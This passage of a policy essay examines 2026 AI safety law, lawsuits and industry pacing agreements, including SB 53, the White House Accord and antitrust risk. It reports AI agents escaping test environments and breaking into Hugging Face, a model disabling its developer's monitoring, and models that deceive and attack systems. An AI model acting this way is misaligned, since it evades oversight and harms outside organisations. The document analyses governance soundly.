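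Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, did not find the text ambiguous. Encode had sponsored SB 53, so he had an interest in seeing the law enforced. The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, noted that the law required little of OpenAI, which could choose its own plan and change it when necessary. His strongest argument was that OpenAI could have fixed any unclear wording before the release.

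The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. No finding or penalty over the complaint had become public by early December 2026. The central legal question, how far a developer may rely on its own reading of a rule it wrote, therefore remains open. Courts interpreting a contract often read an unclear term against the party that drafted it. If California's courts treated safety frameworks the same way, vague wording would put developers at risk instead of protecting them.

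Anthropic has dealt with the problem by writing two documents. Its Responsible Scaling Policy describes what it intends to do, and a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, as Williams and Freund note, is meant to meet its legal obligations. OpenAI also published a compliance document in May 2026. Separate documents let a company set ambitious goals without turning each one into a possible violation. They also let the company's lawyers keep the enforceable document modest, and readers may assume that the better-known document is the binding one. SB 53's ban on misleading statements still applies to the non-binding document, because it covers everything the company says about managing catastrophic risks.

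Fines alone give a large developer little incentive to make its policy vague. If a company released five models a year and had a 10% chance of breaking a precise rule each time, it could expect to pay at most $500,000 a year in fines (5 × 0.1 × $1 million). But it would also have to consider legal fees, bad publicity and the possibility that other claimants would use an official finding against it. The easiest way for its lawyers to reduce these risks is to remove a number from the policy.

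Lawmakers can limit the damage by requiring some precision. The EU's Code, for example, calls for measurable levels of risk. SB 53 has a weaker safeguard. It requires a developer to publish any material change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons. Critics can then see when a company deletes a number, but the attorney general cannot make the company restore it.

### Do these laws freeze weak practice?

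Critics of these laws worry that a legal duty will lock in current practice just as the dangers change. SB 53 is a good example. Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (August 2026) cited a Politico report that the Hugging Face break-in had fallen outside the law's rules on disclosure and enforcement. OpenAI still told the public about the break-in.

An attack by about 700 agents could fall outside the law because of how it defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the risk must be one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. The Assembly's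 analysis shows that legislators had narrowed some of these categories to incidents that result in harm. That made sense if the aim was to avoid trivial reports, but it also excluded the near miss from which regulators had most to learn.

OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would require developers to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, where the agents reached five customer datasets. It would not obviously cover an agent that disables its own developer's monitoring, which OpenAI later reported had happened, though the company separately asked for stronger protection against models that evade internal controls. OpenAI proposed these amendments after its own accident, so it knows the problem well, but it also has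 an interest in a definition that suits it.

Defenders of SB 53 can reply that it leaves the content of the framework open, so a developer can improve its tests without waiting for legislators. From January 2027, the state's technology department must recommend every year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. That review doesn't cover the definition of an incident, which failed in 2026. The EU is better placed to make updates because the Commission can have the Code revised without reopening the AI Act.

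Legal minimums have so far shown little sign of discouraging developers from doing more. OpenAI tightened its training rules and accepted embedded evaluators in 2026, although neither SB 53 nor the Code required those specific measures. But it did so after a public embarrassment. In a year without one, a company with a tight budget might ask its safety staff to justify doing more than the law requires.

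Rost objects to relying on published test results because models may recognise the tests, and the same objection applies to these laws. He borrows a three-part definition of accountability: someone must be able to observe a company's conduct, a competent body must be able to make the company justify that conduct, and that body must be able to impose consequences. SB 53 makes conduct easier to observe and provides for some consequences. It does little to make companies justify their conduct, because the attorney general can investigate and sue but has no regular process for questioning a developer before a release. The EU's AI Office comes closer to meeting that requirement.

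### Do they favour large firms?

Fixed compliance costs take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If meeting a law cost a hypothetical $10 million a year, a developer with revenue of $500 million would spend 2% of it on compliance, while one with $67 billion would spend about 0.015%. Large developers can also help write rules that match what they already do, leaving newcomers to catch up.

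SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. Those whose models exceed the computing threshold must still publish basic facts, such as a model's intended uses, and report critical incidents. Companies just above the revenue limit therefore most need relief, and legislators could help them by phasing in duties as revenue rises.

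Exempting small firms is risky because a model can be just as dangerous when its developer has little money. California's legislature acknowledged this in SB 53, finding that smaller companies, or those behind the frontier, might pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state might then need more legislation. A start-up with a few hundred staff could train a model that helps people attack software, and the state would require it to do little more than publish a web page about the model.

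Support from large developers is weak evidence that a law is designed to protect them. Anthropic backed SB 53, OpenAI at first opposed it, and both had to comply. The revenue threshold would also be an odd way to keep out competitors, since it spares smaller companies. Large companies more plausibly influenced how strict the law's requirements for them would be. The maximum fine fell by 90% while the bill was in the legislature, and only large developers could benefit from that because the penalty applies only to them.

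### Enforcement up to December 2026

Neither California under SB 53 nor the European Commission under its new powers is publicly known to have fined a frontier developer. The most important case of 2026 relies on older laws instead. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued it on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents.

California's suit against OpenAI makes two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first is that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, partly by misleading people about how safely it develops and tests models. The second is that its testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is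 brought directly under SB 53, but a business practice that breaks another law can also violate the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that it kept tests under strict control and constant oversight (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the complaint's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The higher figure comes from OpenAI's own reports to the state and is not a count of confirmed attacks on other companies. Even so, the difference shows that a subpoena can obtain information that a voluntary report may leave out.

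In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened. He has a point about fairness, since Anthropic had admitted break-ins by its own models.

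American courts have long been wary of the excuse that everyone in an industry does the same. In a 1932 case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm they could have avoided if they had heard the forecast on working radios. Few tugs carried them at the time. The judge, Learned Hand, held the owner liable anyway, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt an available precaution. That was a negligence case and Bonta's claims rest on different law, but the reasoning would limit how far developers can protect themselves by settling on a low standard together.

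Bonta seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two OpenAI entities named, the total would be $400,000. It would be far higher if the court instead counted every Californian it found OpenAI had misled. Bonta also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations and change how it works, which could matter much more than the fines. Such cases often take years.

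California has a lot to lose if it drives AI companies away. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state's AI industry attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but legislators who have to balance the budget may be more cautious about imposing new duties on the industry.

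Four non-profit organisations, including Public Citizen, had sued four days before him. Their suit, the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. It cites incidents such as an attempt to hack a university's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, but private groups can use the Unfair Competition Law to get around that limit. They will have to show that they lost money or property of their own, which may be difficult for campaigners concerned about a danger to everyone.

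These cases show that a safety promise can have legal force without any AI law, because a company that misdescribes its practices may be deceiving the public. This legal risk creates the same temptation to promise less, and it extends to developers in states without a law like SB 53. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had concealed ChatGPT's risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reported that Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, later asked for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from working on frontier models without third-party oversight. If a judge granted it, OpenAI would face compulsory outside checks well before the first audits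 are due in Illinois.

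## Setting standards and slowing down together

No American law in force at the end of 2026 limited how fast developers could make their models more capable. A developer that slows down alone gives its rivals time to overtake it, so that year several company leaders and employees proposed slowing down together.

Most precautions don't need such an agreement. A company can add filters, tighten its security or admit outside evaluators on its own. But how much a company loses by delaying depends on what its rivals do in the meantime. Anthropic's waiting periods give a rough idea of how much this matters. Acting alone, the company decided to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop later ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days under a law that would bind every frontier company, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA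 de frontera*. The two rules don't cover exactly the same models, but the proposed legal wait is roughly four to six times as long.

Some other safeguards do little good unless companies cooperate. If one developer discovers how an agent escaped from a test environment, others can fix the same weakness only if that developer tells them. Incident reports are hard to compare when each company uses its own definition of an incident. A developer can also choose a lenient auditor if the industry has no common standard for auditors.

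### Proposals from July to November 2026

In July, staff of AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later, Amodei used the same phrase for his own plan and linked to the letter, which suggests that it had some influence on him.

Also in July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called for an American body that would test the most powerful models before the public could use them. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) quotes his view that industry would probably have to provide most of the money, since the body would need first-rate specialists and a lot of computing power.

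Unlike Hassabis's proposal, which was about testing, Amodei's essay of 12 September was about the speed of development. Amodei wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how powerful AI goes wrong. He compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do deceive, cheat and attack computer systems, so researchers can learn from them. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. By this argument, an agreement to delay new models would achieve little if developers kept their staff and chips on the same projects.

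Amodei also feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face might be able to take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that he does not explain how he reached this forecast. The objection is fair and weakens his case for acting within months, but the case for acting at all also rests on break-ins that had already happened.

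*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists three things from Amodei's essay that companies could limit: the computing power used for training, the way developers structure their training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI. Companies could also agree on checkpoints, which would be if-then commitments shared by every company. For example, if a model could exploit software flaws at a certain success rate, its developer would have to show that the model met specified alignment standards before going further.

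A cap on computing power would probably be the easiest of these to check, since large data centres are hard to hide. But a cap might have missed the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic, which had causes other than more computing power. By November, Amodei preferred capability thresholds. Under his proposal, an agency could block the training or release of a model above a threshold if safety had not improved to match. He gave no values for the thresholds, and the agency would have the same trouble with ambiguous tests that developers already have.

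Elon Musk suggested that companies test each other's models before release, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies" (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*). This would extend the 2025 exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic to unreleased models. It would also include Chinese developers directly, whereas Amodei leaves coordination with China to governments. But each company would learn how capable its rivals' next models were, and in the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, that kind of knowledge makes competitors take more risks.

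### The planned Standards Authority

By mid-September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been working on Hassabis's idea for several weeks. Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch a standards body by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

The three companies had wanted federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, so they decided to go ahead without the government, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. The reports did not cover what it could do to a member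 that broke the rules.

Certifying auditors could be the authority's most important power. Developers have promised the White House that they will hire auditors, and Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. If customers and officials accepted the authority's certificate as proof of an auditor's competence, the authority would in effect decide how demanding an audit had to be. Audited companies would then have a strong interest in who ran the authority.

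Better testing would not be enough by itself. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She wants measurement standards, a way to report failed checks to the right outsiders, a duty to fix the faults, and clear rules on who is responsible for what. Three companies can write standards and reporting rules for themselves, but they will find it much harder to make one of the three fix a fault it would rather leave alone.

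### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and senior executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes much of its text. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into computer systems in unintended ways.
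2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

Banks and other public companies already use this arrangement, and it would fill the gap in internal auditing that Stelling and colleagues found in most developers' frameworks. The fourth layer matters too, because managers can earn a bonus for a launch, while directors on an independent committee have less to gain from hurrying.

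However, the auditor checks whether the controls operate "as intended", and the company decides what it intends. Suppose a developer designs a monitor to read one in every hundred of its agents' actions. An auditor could truthfully confirm that the monitor works as intended even though it misses 99% of them. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop better standards, which could close this gap, but none of the four layers requires anyone to slow down.

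The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty or penalties, and no federal agency supervises it. According to Mondaq, the signatories did not settle who qualifies as an independent auditor or what methods an auditor should use, and they do not have to publish audit results. They did write that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

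On 3 December, members of Trump's AI task force met the companies and set dates, which CNA reports from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor; announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; "aim to have" an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

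A company must hire its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may at first have no agreed standards to measure the controls against. In *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, LaCasse describes the deadlines as binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one.

The dates are still useful, because the Seoul commitments had no deadline and that gave Google an excuse for its late model card. After 31 December, journalists can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is. A company that cannot answer will have missed a deadline it agreed to only weeks earlier.

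### The Paris call and the Dumfries House Principles

Two international declarations followed in November and December. Six governments and ten companies endorsed the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards, and to disclosing what their models can do and where they fail. BetaKit reports that they also committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong. This promise is more serious than anything in the Accord, but its value depends on what counts as going wrong and who decides.

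The ten Dumfries House Principles came out of a meeting of AI leaders that King Charles hosted in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that organises discussions on international affairs, ran the confidential talks that followed and published the principles on 4 December. They require AI to be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans to always stay in control because the "stakes are ultimate" (Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*). IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) also mentions "prudence at the frontier", which comes closest to the idea of pacing.

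It is unclear whether the companies signed the guidelines. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists them as signatories, while The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) describes guidelines "developed with" them. The difference matters for a norm because helping to draft a text creates a weaker expectation of compliance than signing it.

| | White House Accord | Paris call | Dumfries House Principles |
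|---|---|---|---|
| **Companies** | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Ten, including Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Google or Meta | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and others took part |
| **Governments** | United States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands, Norway | None named as a party |
| **Content** | Controls, internal checks, outside audits, board oversight | Testing, disclosure, warnings, common standards, shutdown when systems go wrong | Broad principles on human control, safety, fairness, work and the environment |
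| **Follow-up** | Dates, but no penalties | Enforcement unclear | Not intended as a system of regulation |

The strongest features are the Accord's dates and the Paris call's promise to shut systems down. Anthropic and OpenAI accepted both documents, so critics can hold them to more than Google or Meta, which signed only the Accord. The Dumfries principles are too general for anyone to identify a breach. John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed them but said that engineers now had to put them into practice, starting by deciding who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

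Neither the American nor the Chinese government signed the Paris call, which is still open for others to sign. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants leaders to ratify a global agreement on AI at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. At the current pace, developers will have released several more generations of models by then.

### When safety talks become an illegal agreement

American competition law limits what developers can agree among themselves. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most cooperation between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits against its harm to competition. They treat a few practices as illegal whatever the justification, including price fixing and agreements whose only purpose is to limit output. Holland & Knight warn that a court might see a pacing agreement as the latter.

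The risk therefore depends largely on what the companies agree to do. Warning each other about a new jailbreak makes their products safer for customers without limiting anyone's sales. Shared testing methods are also fairly safe, provided each company still decides for itself what to release. The risk is higher if they all promise to withhold any model that fails a shared test, and highest if they simply agree to slow their progress. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with joint investment in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

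Good intentions give limited protection under antitrust law. A society of engineers had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. AI developers could reply that the engineers protected their fees indefinitely, whereas a short delay for testing would leave companies free to compete on price and quality. The distinction is reasonable, but no developer could be sure that a judge would accept it.

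Antitrust law makes it risky for companies to promise caution on the condition that their rivals do the same. A company that pauses for its own reasons has made no agreement, even if others then pause too. But if two companies each sign a promise to be careful provided the other signs, they have made an agreement. This kind of promise best removes the disadvantage of being careful alone, but it also most clearly exposes them to a lawsuit.

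Amodei wrote in a footnote that some kinds of coordination would need "government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions", and he has asked for a narrow waiver. Lawmakers, regulators and smaller technology companies resisted the request, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse".

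Most specialists in competition law think a waiver is unnecessary. Most of the panel of specialists in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance from the authorities. One panelist noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another thought Congress would write rules that new technology would soon make obsolete. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

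The Justice Department usually gives guidance through a business review letter, in which it says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. Such a letter would suit a body that sets testing standards or circulates incident reports. It would be less useful for an outright limit on speed, because private parties could still sue. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act also gives joint projects only partial protection.

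On 18 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, four consumers brought a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* allege an agreement to slow the improvement of competing products (Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They want an injunction and three times their losses in damages.

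The plaintiffs allege that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and their complaint cites no leaked emails or secret meetings. They present Amodei's essay as the offer and Sam Altman's reply as the acceptance. They also argue that Amodei's request for a waiver shows he knew the plan was legally risky, and that Altman's remark about not waiting for one shows intent. They don't claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake.

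The companies can obviously answer that agreeing the industry should slow down is not the same as promising to do it, and that the pauses of 2026 came at different times and mostly followed each company's own accidents. The joint work on a standards body is harder for them to explain because it involved meetings. The court has not yet tested these points. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported that on 16 November a federal judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same suit, but that decision was procedural.

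Even a weak lawsuit can affect developers' behaviour. Public statements are one of the few ways developers can create the expectations that norms depend on. If plaintiffs can use those statements as evidence of a conspiracy, company lawyers will advise executives to say less. Private agreements would be even harder to defend, so developers would probably coordinate less overall.

### What older industries learned

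A government can remove most of this legal risk by supervising the cooperation. Three American industries that regulated themselves with different amounts of state backing show what else supervision can change.

The chemical industry relied mainly on its members' promises to regulate themselves. In December 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies lost public trust. In 1988 the American trade association began requiring its members to join a programme called Responsible Care and follow its codes on matters such as pollution and emergency planning. The association could expel companies that ignored the codes, but in the early years it expelled none, and outsiders did not check compliance.

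In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) used official records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996 to compare members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, with other chemical companies. Members improved more slowly than non-members. This may be partly because a voluntary programme with no penalties can attract dirtier companies, which benefit more from its good name.

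A later study by Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme did reduce accidents at members' plants. An explosion destroys a company's own equipment and hurts its workers, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. A shared code may therefore help companies do what already serves their interests, even when it fails to protect outsiders. AI developers face a similar division between harm to customers, as when an agent damages their files, and harm to outsiders, as when a model helps a stranger make a weapon.

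After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect plants and share lessons. Each company had a reason to care how the others behaved, because a serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. The title of Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes this situation.

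INPO inspects and rates each nuclear plant, and its leaders have compared the results in front of the industry's chief executives. Poor ratings can also raise a plant's insurance premiums. The process is confidential, so operators can be frank, but the public learns little from it.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows the power and limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the plant for years without getting the changes it wanted. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after finding that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that senior management was to blame, and the company's top executives soon left. INPO was much more persuasive once the government had closed the plant.

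AI developers resemble nuclear operators in that an incident at one company concerns them all. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. But most American utilities in the 1980s had a local monopoly, so they could teach each other to run safer plants without losing customers, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI compete for the same customers. AI also has no regulator that can withhold a licence, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can.

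FINRA has the most state backing. It grew out of a 1938 law that allowed brokers to form associations supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Brokerage firms that deal with the public generally have to belong. FINRA can fine them, suspend them or bar people from the business, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. Its members pay for it, as Hassabis proposed for AI.

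SEC supervision also helps with competition law. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that stock exchanges could set fixed commissions, which would normally be illegal price-fixing, because Congress had given the SEC power over them. AI companies could not rely on the same argument for a body that no agency supervises.

FINRA still misses misconduct. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC all examined Bernard Madoff's brokerage firm repeatedly without discovering his enormous fraud. Legal power helps only when inspectors know where to look, which is a particular worry in AI because the inspectors' tests are unreliable.

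| Body | Sanction | State backing |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in its early years | Expulsion from the trade association, not used in practice | None for the programme |
| INPO | Bad ratings in front of other chief executives, higher insurance premiums, pressure on boards | A separate regulator that can shut plants |
| FINRA | Fines, suspensions and bans | Compulsory membership under SEC supervision |
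| Standards Authority for Frontier AI, as planned in September 2026 | Not yet described | None |

The planned authority is nominally modelled on FINRA but lacks the two things that make FINRA effective: compulsory membership and a state-backed power to punish. On present plans it would look more like early Responsible Care. Three cases are too few to prove that sanctions caused the different results, since the industries also differed in size, technology and competition, but they suggest that the authority would need what FINRA has. It could gain some power to punish without Congress if members signed contracts allowing it to fine them, or if insurers and large customers refused to deal with companies it had suspended. Such refusals would raise competition problems of their own if the members organised them.

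### Whether leading companies are protecting themselves

Critics suspect that the leading developers want rules to keep smaller rivals out. Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Il Foglio makes an economic argument about Anthropic, which has accepted embedded evaluators and wants governments to require them of everyone else. A rule that a company already follows adds little to its own costs but can add a lot to its competitors', an effect economists call "raising rivals' costs".

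The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that new companies could not afford the burden, and it questions how independent the evaluators are. It says METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. It also says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Such ties are a good reason for someone other than the developers to choose and pay evaluators. They do not show that METR has been lenient, and its review of Anthropic's August risk report suggests it has not, since the review cast doubt on the company's claim to be below a threshold.

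Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that an unrestrained race is likely to end badly. But he argues that Amodei's company should not set the pace, because it was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". For him that makes the plan realistic, but his competitors may well read it as a promise that the leaders will stay ahead.

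Whether leading developers would stay in front depends on who has to slow down. Suppose a leading developer improves by 14 points a year on the Epoch index, and a smaller rival improves equally fast but is 7 points, or six months, behind. If an agreement halves only the leader's speed, the rival catches up in a year. If it halves the speed of both, the gap stays at 7 points, but the rival needs a year instead of six months to reach the leader's current level.

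Amodei's November proposals look more like the first, at least on paper. Diario TI reports that the law he wants would apply only to frontier companies and would not exempt them from lawsuits. He would also let states demand more than the federal minimum. He says self-regulation is not enough, because a single company that failed to comply could endanger the public. OpenAI has backed a bipartisan House bill that would require frontier developers to admit outside evaluators. Companies that only wanted to burden small competitors would be unlikely to ask for rules that exempt those competitors.

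A rival six months behind the frontier will soon reach it, and a rule meant to prevent dangerous models would then have to cover that rival too, which would help preserve the leaders' advantage. Exempting the rival would weaken the protection. The designers of a safety agreement cannot avoid this conflict entirely, but they can avoid making it worse. They can base duties on what a model can do instead of who built it, publish the tests that a newcomer must pass, and help small companies pay for them. They can also leave out restrictions unrelated to safety, such as limits on prices or customers.

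Gomez says he doesn't object to guardrails, only to who writes them and whose interests they protect. His company, Cohere, signed the Paris call alongside Anthropic and OpenAI, which supports this. If the Standards Authority gave smaller developers, customers and independent scientists enough votes to overrule its founders, it would be much harder to call it a cartel. This arrangement would also test the founders' motives better, because they would have to accept standards they had not chosen.
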